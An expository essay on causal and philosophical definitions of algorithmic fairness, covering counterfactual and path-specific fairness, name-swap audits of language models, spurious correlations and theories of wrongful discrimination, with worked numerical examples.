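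Half of their argument holds under the common assumption that the background factors are statistically independent of the attribute. If a fair predictor relies only on those factors, its predictions will then have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a similar proof for a famous case from the 1970s, assuming no hidden confounders. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of women. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Even if every department treated men and women alike, the university would fail demographic parity, and the proof implies that it would also fail the original form of counterfactual fairness.

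In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter try to show that parity implies counterfactual fairness. They take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor *u*. They then define a new predictor that returns *u*. Changing the attribute doesn't change *u* in the causal model they have just written down, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

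Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construction as if it were a real cause. An example with two possible scores shows the problem. In one world, half of all people would score 60 whether or not they belonged to group A, and the other half would score 80 either way. In another world, half would score 60 as members and 80 as non-members, and the other half would score 80 as members and 60 as non-members. In both worlds, half of each group scores 60 and half scores 80, so a university that relies on raw scores satisfies parity. Its predictions are counterfactually fair in the first world but unfair to every applicant in the second, because membership there changes everyone's score by 20 points.

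No data can distinguish the two worlds, not even data from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random, because nobody takes the same test both as a member and as a non-member. In Silva's example, scores follow a bell curve, and *ρ* is the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. This correlation is 1 in the first of our worlds and −1 in the second. Unlike parity, counterfactual fairness depends on *ρ*.

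Counterfactual fairness can also hold without parity when the protected attribute has causes. Suppose religion is the protected attribute, birthplace influences religion, and a predictor uses only birthplace. Changing a person's religion would not change where they were born, so the predictor is counterfactually fair, but its average predictions would still differ between religions. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should probably protect birthplace as well.

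Silva is right that the two definitions differ. But Rosenblatt and Witter state that they choose the causal model themselves, so their theorem can be read as a useful warning that a company free to pick its own causal model could present any predictor that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the equations in such models are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments. The verdict on the test score also depends on these equations. If half the members of group A lost 10 points and the other half lost none, adding 5 to every member's score would close the average gap but leave half of them 5 points too low and the other half 5 points too high.

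### Swapping names in paired prompts

Nobody has a causal model of everything that users might tell a chatbot, so researchers usually just compare a language model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a stated identity. Social scientists have long run such experiments on people, called audit studies. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses at length one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names. The names affected how often employers called back.

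This test is easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness, but it skips part of the third step. It changes the attribute and leaves every other fact in the prompt unchanged, including facts the attribute influenced. The two approaches give opposite results for the group A member who scored 65.

| Predictor | Actual member | Same person outside the group | Same score, group label swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
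| Raw score | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Score plus 5 for members | 70 | 70 | 65 |

Counterfactual fairness compares the first two predictions in each row, so the raw score fails and the adjusted score passes. A paired-prompt test compares the first prediction with the last and gives the opposite results. Kusner and colleagues explain why in an appendix. If we hold the score at 65 and swap the label, we are comparing two different people, a member whose aptitude is 70 and a non-member whose aptitude is 65.

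A paired prompt is therefore a good test of fairness only when the other facts in the prompt need no correction for the person's group. Someone has to judge whether this is so before the experiment starts. A request for code to reverse a linked list meets the condition, but a request to assess a job applicant might not if discrimination has affected the applicant's grades or work history.

Changing the name in a prompt changes everything the model infers from it, which may include class and nationality as well as race. Steering and ablation instead edit the model's internal representation by targeting one direction in the activations, though they also have side effects. The two methods can therefore give different results. If swapping the name changes the answer but editing the representation of race does not, the name may have affected the answer through something other than race, or the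 model may also store race elsewhere. If only the edit changes the answer, the model can use race, but that name doesn't cause it to.

Prompt swaps also show how much a model's output depends on the identity in the prompt. In Robbani's survey experiments, swapping a respondent's entire identity barely moved Mistral-7B's predictions, and the changes were not reliably towards the new group's real answers. If a researcher then steered the model and moved its predictions much further, the result would be little evidence of how the model treats identities it reads in ordinary prompts.

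### Different cues, different verdicts

A researcher who wants to swap a user's race must choose how the prompt will reveal it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that choice matters. They started with 501 questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. They picked questions whose right answers, in their judgment, do not depend on the user's race or gender, and expanded them into about 14,400 versions.

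They then signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, in several ways. Some prompts included a first name, some stated the identity outright, and some began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group. For race, they also had a model rewrite the questions in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker checked the results. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

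Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer given without a cue, then correlated these shifts across cues. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled a Black user and a white user, but about 0.66 when two different kinds of cue signalled the same race. The models' answers depended more on how the prompt revealed the user's race than on which race it revealed. Chance differences between individual names can't explain this, because three lists of names with little overlap produced almost identical shifts.

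Conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. For gender, this also happened in eight combinations. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for instance, the model appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others. Compared with the direction that most cues agreed on, using a single cue would have led a researcher to a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

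These percentages need some care because the majority of cues isn't necessarily right. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed with it most often, and they are closer to how real users reveal who they are. Many of the gaps are also small; with this many prompts, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The largest dialect gaps, in OLMo2, were between 4% and 8%.

Part of the explanation is that some cues give the model little information about race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it correctly identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. The model's advice also differed more by the race it guessed than by the race the researchers had signalled. In GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the guessed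 race was associated with a difference of $1,239 and the signalled race with a difference of $238.

Cues also change other features of a prompt, such as its readability. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read, dialect made them easier, and a standard readability score helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, yet it never guessed that a user who wrote in the dialect was Black. A model may treat groups differently by responding to how they write, much as Van Koevering and Field found with phrasing that is more common among women. If OLMo2 does this, removing its representation of race would leave the gaps in place. The evidence is indirect, though, because asking a model about a user's race doesn't measure its activations. The dialect test also compares Black speech with standard English, which is not specifically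 white.

### The objection that race and sex are not switches

Some critics object to more than the choice of cue. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that discrimination should not be defined as the effect of changing someone's race with all else fixed. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to see how New York treats a white man. Audit studies follow the same logic and are practical to run. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is that the makeup, like the name on a résumé, changes only a sign of race, not that changing a person's race is impossible.

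Kohler-Hausmann believes most academics and judges accept that race is a social construction. On this view, a race is a position in society that slavery, segregation and other practices created over centuries, and that position affects what other facts about a person mean to those around them. A hoodie, for example, can get its wearer killed because of race. Two people in hoodies who supposedly differ only in race therefore also differ in what their clothes mean to a police officer. Kohler-Hausmann adds that the word "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so measuring an effect can't establish discrimination without a moral theory of how people ought to be treated.

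*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at causal models themselves. These models assume modularity, which means that we can change one causal link without changing the others. In the paper's example, a causal model treats Sunday Mass as an effect of being Catholic. By modularity, we could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means. But going to Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it can't also be a separate effect of Catholicism.

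Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In a causal model of the Berkeley admissions, sex influences the choice of department. They argue that the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If we imagine a world without that expectation, we have changed what sex is, and we may learn little about discrimination in our world from how an admissions officer would treat women in that one.

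Their best example is attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, would be acting irrationally and perhaps cruelly. We wouldn't put this in the same category as sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the pattern of social expectations around sex, and a causal model removes that pattern when it isolates the effect of sex alone. They don't conclude that every use of sex is wrong, and they accept that deciding which uses are wrong still takes a moral theory.

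Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat a variable such as race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. Swapping names on job applications, for example, changes the race that an employer perceives. They also think denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive, because a complaint of unfairness depends on a plausible causal chain from race to the outcome.

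Silva is blunter and calls the claim that race is too complex to be a cause a "zombie" argument. He repeats a jibe that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for a testing company, which would benefit if neither could affect anyone's score. The jibe doesn't answer the argument, and it doesn't apply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who accept that we can change such features for one person. They say we can easily tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, but they object that this doesn't change what "Catholic" means in society.

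Weinberger gives a better reply, which is that an audit study only needs to change a signal of race, such as the applicant's name, and not the applicant's race. The employer's reaction is informative because such names carry information about race outside the experiment. This reply is compatible with the view that race is a social construction, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine the applicant living a different life.

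Weinberger also rejects Greiner and Rubin's simpler reply, which replaces race with the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer's perception can explain why an applicant got no call, but not how earlier discrimination left the applicant with fewer qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as racial discrimination, and note that court cases may depend on the answer.

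Weinberger's reply supports paired-prompt tests better than it supports the full definition of counterfactual fairness, which may require us to work out how a person's life would have gone in another group. In the test-score example, we can avoid this by treating the 5 points as a measurement error, with the test understating members' aptitude by that amount. We can't do this where membership has affected the aptitude itself, for example through worse schools.

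Chatbots usually learn about their users only from signals in text, so Weinberger's account suits them well. But the account works only if there is good reason to think that a cue carries information about race and not about something else. Of the cues Tonneau and colleagues tested, a plain statement of the user's race comes closest to meeting that condition, but it is also the cue users are least likely to give when they ask about a salary or a symptom.

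## Permitted and forbidden causal paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids a protected attribute from influencing a decision by any route. This is often too strong, as the Berkeley admissions show. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of sex through an applicant's choice of department as fair. They require only that the decision stay the same when we change the attribute along the unfair routes.

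Even the usual conclusion about Berkeley depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* describes William Kruskal's objection that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if such a factor exists. For instance, if women applied to the hardest departments only when they were exceptionally well qualified, equal admission rates there would hide discrimination against them.

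A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a path follows the arrows from the attribute to the decision. Let *Π* be the set of forbidden paths. *Ŷ(Π, a′)* is the decision a person would receive if we changed their attribute to *a′* along those paths and left it alone along all others. Path-specific fairness, as Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) define it in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, requires that for every *a′*

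*E[ Ŷ(Π, a′) | W ] = E[ Ŷ | W ]*

Here *E* is an average over people who share the facts in *W*. If *Π* contains every path and *W* contains every observed fact, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness, stated for averages.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path separately is tedious in a large graph. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if any path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

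A proxy, in their sense, is a variable that the attribute influences and that we think should not affect the decision, such as a person's name. A decision *Ŷ* is free of discrimination based on a proxy *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*,

*P( Ŷ | do(Z = z) ) = P( Ŷ | do(Z = z′) )*

The *do* means that we set the proxy's value ourselves. Comparing people who already have different proxy values would not be enough, because they may also differ in other ways.

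The two definitions start from opposite defaults. From the sceptic's viewpoint, as Kilbertus and colleagues call it, every path from the attribute is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, while from the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

### Splitting a gap in hiring scores

Suppose a program scores job applicants, and *A* is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. On average, members have two years less experience and live four kilometres further from the office. The program also subtracts a point for membership itself.

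*Q = 10 − 2A + U₁*

*Z = 6 + 4A + U₂*

*Ŷ = 50 + 3Q − 0.5Z − A*

*Q* is experience in years and *Z* is distance in kilometres. *U₁* and *U₂* are individual differences that average zero in both groups. On average, non-members score 50 + 30 − 3 = 77 and members score 50 + 24 − 5 − 1 = 68. In a linear model like this one, we find the effect along a path by multiplying the numbers on its arrows.

| Path | Calculation | Effect on members' scores |
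|---|---|---|
| Group → score | −1 | −1 |
| Group → experience → score | −2 × 3 | −6 |
| Group → distance → score | 4 × (−0.5) | −2 |
| All paths | | −9 |

The share of the nine-point gap that counts as discrimination depends on which variables we label resolving. Suppose a member with nine years of experience lives eight kilometres away and scores 72. If experience is resolving and distance is not, we keep her nine years, reduce her distance from eight kilometres to four, and drop the penalty for membership, which raises her score to 75.

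| Resolving variables | Permitted part of the gap | Forbidden part | Her corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Experience | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| Experience and distance | 8 | 1 | 73 |

The applicants and the program are the same in every row. The company might treat distance as resolving if the job involves reaching a hospital within half an hour of a call, and as a proxy if it is a desk job. The default also affects how much of the gap is forbidden. With experience as resolving and distance as a proxy, the sceptic forbids three points of the gap, while the benevolent viewpoint forbids only two because the penalty for membership doesn't pass through a proxy.

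The labels can also conflict. Suppose that people who live further out have fewer jobs nearby, so each extra kilometre reduces their experience by 0.1 years. The new path runs from group to distance to experience to score. The sceptic accepts it because it passes through experience, a resolving variable, but the benevolent viewpoint forbids it because it passes through distance, a proxy. If the company wants to remove the influence of distance, deleting it from the program's inputs won't be enough, because experience still reflects it. Kilbertus and colleagues' method keeps the proxy as an input and gives it a weight that cancels its influence. Here, each kilometre reduces experience by 0.1 years and each year of experience adds three points, so the program would have to add 0.3 points for each kilometre.

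Yu, Park and Moon (2026) split gaps in a similar way for real models in *PopResume*. They used US population statistics to build 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, so that qualifications, names and addresses vary with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. Language models, some of which read the résumés as images, scored each one from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues treated education and experience as permitted paths, and names and addresses as forbidden ones.

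The study covered 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 53, both kinds of route had a significant effect. In six, only the qualifications mattered, and in another six, only the names and addresses did. In six more, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, so an auditor who compared average scores would have found no gap.

In 80 of the combinations, the résumé neither stated the attribute nor showed it in a photo, yet Yu and colleagues report a direct effect in 49 of these. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. But a model that sees only a résumé can respond to an applicant's sex only through something in the résumé, such as the name, which they had already counted as a separate route. A measured "direct" effect is whatever the listed variables don't account for. Here it may include some of the influence of individual names,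 because Yu and colleagues merged the categories of variables with many values.

### One component can carry both kinds of influence

Discrimination can be impossible to detect from the data even when the variables are labelled. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds that have identical statistics. In the first, the best predictor copies a resolving variable, and all of the attribute's influence passes through that variable. In the second, the best predictor adds the attribute to another feature, and the sum equals the resolving variable. The two predictors give the same scores, but only the second exhibits unresolved discrimination.

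A number inside a neural network can be ambiguous in the same way, but a researcher can change the network's inputs one at a time to see which ones change the number. Suppose a language model has a component *c* that represents a person's competence. Its value is 3 if the text says the person is a surgeon and 0 if the text states no profession. The value is 1 lower if the name suggests that the person is Black. When asked how suitable someone is to lead an operation, the model gives a rating of 50 + 10*c*.

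| Stated profession | Race suggested by name | *c* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | White | 3 | 80 |
| Surgeon | Black | 2 | 70 |
| None | White | 0 | 50 |
| None | Black | −1 | 40 |

A probe would show that the model represents competence, which is unobjectionable in a question about surgeons. Steering would show that *c* affects the rating, but not what changes *c* in ordinary use. To learn that, the researcher has to vary the inputs. Changing only the name moves *c* by 1, and changing only the profession moves it by 3. To check that the name affects the rating through *c*, she can switch to the name that suggests a Black surgeon while holding *c* at 3, its value for the name that suggests a white surgeon. The rating stays at 80, so the name's whole ten-point effect passes through *c*.

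Whether profession's influence on *c* is acceptable depends partly on what *c* goes on to affect, so it can be acceptable in one answer and dubious in another. If the model also uses *c* to decide whose account of a road accident to believe, a surgeon gets extra credit for a profession that has no bearing on what they saw. A verdict of bias therefore applies to a whole route from an input to an output, and inspecting *c* alone reveals little about whether that route is biased.

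Ablation removes both influences by fixing *c* at 0, which gives everyone a rating of 50. The gap between names closes, but the model no longer prefers a surgeon to someone with no stated profession. A more precise correction would add 1 to *c* whenever the name suggests that the person is Black, and leave the effect of profession alone. This correction has to use race. Kilbertus and colleagues find more generally that a predictor without access to the attribute can cancel the attribute's unresolved influence only by also losing some of the influence that resolving variables carry.

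The written reasoning that some models produce before answering can also combine influences in this way. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a model decided whether to accept job candidates. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified, which sounds like a legitimate concern, were among those that pushed it most strongly towards rejection. But the researchers also compared versions of eight résumés that presented the candidate as a Black woman or a white man. On average, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the effect of identity on the decision. This figure comes from a regression, which is weaker evidence than editing the sentences would be, and the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

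### What the constraints cost

Forbidding a path can harm the people it is meant to protect. Nilforoshan and colleagues show this for a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. In their example, race affects educational opportunities, which in turn affect both preparation and test scores. The college sees only an applicant's race and test score, *x*, and the value of admitting them is

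*u(x) = P( graduates if admitted | x ) + λ·G*

*G* is 1 for applicants from an underrepresented group and 0 for others. Officials may disagree about *λ*, the weight they give to diversity, provided it isn't negative. They agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

The first theorem is that, for almost every distribution of applicants and any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, the college could adopt another policy that all these officials would prefer. In the example, the alternative produces more graduates and a more diverse class.

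"Almost every" has a technical meaning here, close to the sense in which a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly a half. The theorem assumes that *W* takes finitely many values, at least two of which can occur in every group, and that the values of *u* for a person's actual and counterfactual selves have a smooth joint distribution, so that one never determines the other exactly. The exceptions include some ordinary cases, such as a question about how to reverse a linked list. The user's sex carries no information about the solution, so forbidding its influence doesn't make the answer worse. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much better the alternative policy is.

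In the simulated example of 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of admission. A second theorem explains why. It applies when *W* contains everything the college sees and when applicants with any given score could have had any other score if their race had been different.

Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. Fairness requires their average chance to stay at 90% when we change their race along the forbidden path. With their race changed, they could have had any score, so that average covers everyone in the other group. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so an average of 90% means everyone in the other group has exactly 90%. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group 90% too. The college has to lower this shared chance to match its number of places.

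This result doesn't apply to the earlier test-score example, because membership lowers every score by exactly 5 points. A college that admits non-members who score at least 70 and members who score at least 65 is counterfactually fair without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention such exceptions but expect them to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently. The second theorem also doesn't apply when *W* leaves out some of what the college sees, although the first typically still does.

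Silva doesn't discuss these theorems, but his defence of counterfactual fairness is relevant to them. He argues that the definition constrains predictions, and that a college can pursue other aims when it turns predictions into decisions, for example by setting a minimum intake from a particular background. This avoids the theorems, which concern decisions, only because the final decision no longer has to be counterfactually fair.

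Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that blocking a causal path reduces a predictor's accuracy. For each path, they calculate how much accuracy is lost and how much of the gap between groups disappears. On real datasets, they found fairness and accuracy almost always in tension. A company could use these figures to find the path it can block with the least loss of accuracy, but it would need other grounds to decide which path it ought to block.

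Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint, write the value of diversity into *u* and choose the policy with the best expected results. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) also moves fairness into the goal, but for a different reason. In its example, an employer uses the age and gender on job applications to predict who will take parental leave. Parental leave is the protected attribute, and it doesn't influence the application because it happens later. Any policy based on the application is therefore counterfactually fair, including one that rejects people because they are likely to take leave.

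Their test is whether the employer would still benefit from knowing about the leave if it already knew how good the applicant's work would be. If so, the goal is unfair and the employer should adjust it, for instance by comparing each person's working hours with the average for people who take the same leave. The test handles a case that the causal definitions miss, but somebody still has to decide that quality of work is the "essential feature". Jørgensen and colleagues compare this decision to choosing resolving variables, and say it takes ethical intuitions as well as knowledge of the field.

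### Where the labels come from

A causal graph can record a judgement about which influences are legitimate, but the judgement has to come from outside the graph. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) leaves it to the user. In the paper's example, an analyst wants a language model to write profiles of imaginary job applicants. She removes the direct effect of sex on salary but keeps every path that passes through education. If she also permitted the paths through employment status, the method would keep part of the pay gap that it would otherwise remove.

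Causal definitions permit gaps that arise because the attribute and the outcome share a cause, as in the earlier example of religion and birthplace. Permitting these gaps is also a choice, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that researchers who study health disparities include them in what they measure.

Whether a path should be permitted can also depend on why it exists. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers a path from race to income. If the path exists because employers discriminate, a decision based on income passes on their discrimination. The path may be unobjectionable if it exists because members of a group choose to stay out of the "rat race". We could add the employers' discrimination to the graph as another variable, but we would still need a reason to forbid the path that runs through it.

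## What makes an attribute relevant to a task

Machine-learning researchers call a correlation "spurious" when they think a model should not rely on it, but their reasons differ. Bell and Wang (2026) catalogued these reasons in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They searched an academic database for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 713 that had at least one citation and a free copy online. From a random sample of 200, they kept the 49 that were relevant, then added 16 others that these papers often cited. After coding those 65 papers, they settled on four reasons. They then found another 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, for a total of 287, but did not find a fifth reason.

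| Ground | A model should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | hold in data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harm | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person doing the same task would use | 53 (18%) |

A paper could give more than one reason, and the counts show how often researchers gave each reason, not how good it is. Only 12 papers used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. That definition is a poor guide to what a model should use. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, moonlight doesn't cause the tides but could help predict them, because the moon's phase affects both.

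### Where the four grounds disagree

The classifier that detected metal tokens in chest X-rays is at fault on every ground. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. The token helps predict pneumonia only because it shows which hospital an X-ray came from, and the disease is more common at some hospitals than others. The token is therefore irrelevant to the task, and no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it. A network that relies on it may fail at a new hospital, and its mistakes could harm patients.

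Cases about people are harder. Suppose someone asks an image generator for pictures of a nurse and always gets a woman. Most nurses are women, so the correlation will hold in new data, and a human illustrator might well draw a woman too. But Bell and Wang think critics could rightly say the model does harm by reinforcing a stereotype. Whether sex is relevant depends on what the pictures are for. It matters in an illustration of who works in hospitals today, but not in a poster that encourages teenagers to consider nursing.

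The choice of ground also affects the remedy. A developer worried about generalisation might collect photographs of nurses from more countries, but most of those photographs would still show women, so a developer worried about stereotypes would have to depart from the data on purpose.

Filters for abusive comments raise a similar conflict. The word "gay" helps predict abuse because so much online abuse targets minorities, and this correlation is stable. Yet a filter that relies on the word will also remove harmless comments in which gay people mention their own lives. By contrast, in CelebA, a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, so networks trained to recognise hair colour tend to rely on sex. Researchers treat this correlation as spurious because sex is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that relying on it does much harm.

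Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer wants, and rarely on the data alone. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so a developer who requires generalisation must decide which datasets matter. A developer who wants a model to do the task as people do needs an account of how people do it, but some findings about visual perception differ between societies, and developers often want a machine because people are biased. Ye and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their survey by defining a spurious attribute as one that doesn't predict the correct label. This definition leaves out every case where an attribute does predict the label and we still object to its use.

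### The rational assessor

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, propose a relevance criterion, a rule for deciding whether an attribute may bear on a given task. For their task, judging a user's expertise, an attribute is irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate when profession and education are held fixed. They count race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant. They count profession and education as relevant, and also age, but only where it distinguishes children from adults.

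In one of their examples, a user asks how to reverse a linked list and mentions that she is a woman and a developer. By their criterion, a model that represents her as less expert than a male developer is biased, even if it gives both the same answer. That last claim needs separate examination.

The criterion has a natural statistical reading. Let *E* be the user's expertise, *X* the facts we hold fixed and *A* the attribute. Then *A* is irrelevant if

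*P(E | X, A) = P(E | X)*

Read this way, the criterion conflicts with some of Fuentes and Mueller's own classifications. Among developers with the same degree, those with high incomes are more likely to be senior, so a rational assessor who knew a user's income would take it into account. Fuentes and Mueller could reply by adding years of experience to *X*. Income might then predict little more, but the result would depend on what we choose to hold fixed, much as the verdict on a hiring gap depended on which variables we labelled resolving.

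Sometimes holding more facts fixed doesn't help, because the facts reflect earlier bias. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, gives the example of a graduate admissions committee that treats having had a faculty mentor as a sign of intellectual engagement. Professors are more likely to respond to white men who seek a mentor, so the same record means different things for different applicants.

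To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose half the students in every group are highly engaged, and only these students look for a mentor. Suppose also that professors accept 80% of the white men who ask and 50% of the other students who ask.

| Per 200 students | Engaged, with mentor | Engaged, no mentor | Not engaged | Chance that a student without a mentor is engaged |
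|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20/120 = 17% |
| Other students | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50/150 = 33% |

Two applicants without mentors have identical records, but one is twice as likely to be engaged because professors more often turn away students of that applicant's race or sex. A rational assessor should therefore consider race and sex, even though engagement is equally common in every group. This correction favours the students whom professors turned away, just as the five extra points favour members of group A in the test-score example.

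Accurate estimates can also count against members of a disadvantaged group. Suppose a test measures ability with some random error, and average ability differs between two groups. The best estimate of a person's ability combines their score *s* with their group's average *m*:

*estimate = r·s + (1 − r)·m*

Here *r* is the test's reliability, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Take two applicants who both score 80 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, from groups that average 70 and 60. Their estimates are 64 + 14 = 78 and 64 + 12 = 76. The second applicant's estimate is two points lower because of how other people in the group scored. With a reliability of 0.95, the difference shrinks to half a point, and it disappears only if the test is perfect or the averages are equal.

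Whether an attribute counts as relevant depends on what "should" means in the criterion. If a rational assessor is simply one who makes the most accurate estimates, group membership is relevant whenever it improves them, as it does here. If the assessor should ignore the group anyway, that is for a moral reason the criterion doesn't include. Fuentes and Mueller stipulate that race and gender are irrelevant. That is reasonable for a developer's question about linked lists, but researchers need an argument to extend it to other tasks.

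### Why predictive value may not be enough

An attribute can be relevant to a decision-maker's goal and still be a wrongful basis for the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of a restaurant owner who wants to make a profit and realises that racist customers will stay away if he hires staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his goal, but refusing to hire these applicants still seems discriminatory. Deciding on an irrelevant basis isn't always discrimination either. If an employer chooses between applicants by tossing a coin, the toss has nothing to do with the job, but we wouldn't normally call this discrimination against the loser.

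Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. *Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. Each explains some standard cases but explains algorithmic discrimination less well, and Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that any single account will succeed. The case of the applicant who lost two points shows how these accounts differ.

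On the harm-based account that Lippert-Rasmussen helped develop, the loss matters more if her group is already badly off. Many employers may make the same adjustment and together keep the group behind. A standard objection is that one employer's contribution may be too small to make any difference. This objection is weaker when many employers use the same language model, because one developer's choice then affects all their decisions.

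The harm account has more trouble with discrimination that harms nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women. He convinces everyone that her work was poor, and she soon finds a better-paid job. The firing still seems wrong, although she is better off and no one learns of his motive. Defenders of the harm account can say that losing the first job was itself a harm, or that the case reveals bad character rather than a wrong act. Neither reply is very satisfying. The first makes every act of discrimination wrong to some degree by definition, since the word implies disadvantage.

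*Discrimination and Disrespect* (Eidelson, 2015) explains the wrong as disrespect for the person. The employer treats the woman's sex as a reason to give her interests less weight, although it is not one. Eidelson's later article develops a second form of disrespect, which is failing to treat someone as an individual. People partly shape their own lives, so anyone who judges them must give reasonable weight to available evidence of their choices. A bar examiner who rejects an applicant for an old conviction, despite clear evidence of rehabilitation, fails to do this.

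This requirement only adds information to a judgment. Eidelson argues that respecting someone as an individual never requires us to ignore a true and relevant fact about them, including their race. A model fails the requirement if it gives a woman a beginner's explanation after she has said she is a developer, because it disregards evidence of choices she has made. But an assessor who weighs an applicant's test score and then deducts two points for her group may meet it, if the test is the only evidence available. Eidelson allows that there can be other reasons to leave race out, such as the risk of making it more prominent.

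In a dispute about its admissions, Harvard attributed the low personality ratings of Asian American applicants largely to other people, such as school counsellors who may have written worse letters for them. If that was true, Eidelson argues, Harvard may have wronged these applicants by ignoring race and not adjusting for this influence. He wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's race-conscious admissions in 2023, and his argument is about what respect requires, which may differ from what the law permits.

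In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman (2008) argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. Hellman's examples include a law that makes Black passengers sit at the back of a bus and a state's refusal to license drivers under 16. Both sort people by a trait they didn't choose, but the bus law marks some of them as inferior. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on its social meaning, which comes partly from history, and on the power of whoever draws it. The two-point deduction may therefore be demeaning if people have long treated the applicant's group as less intelligent, even if the averages are accurate.

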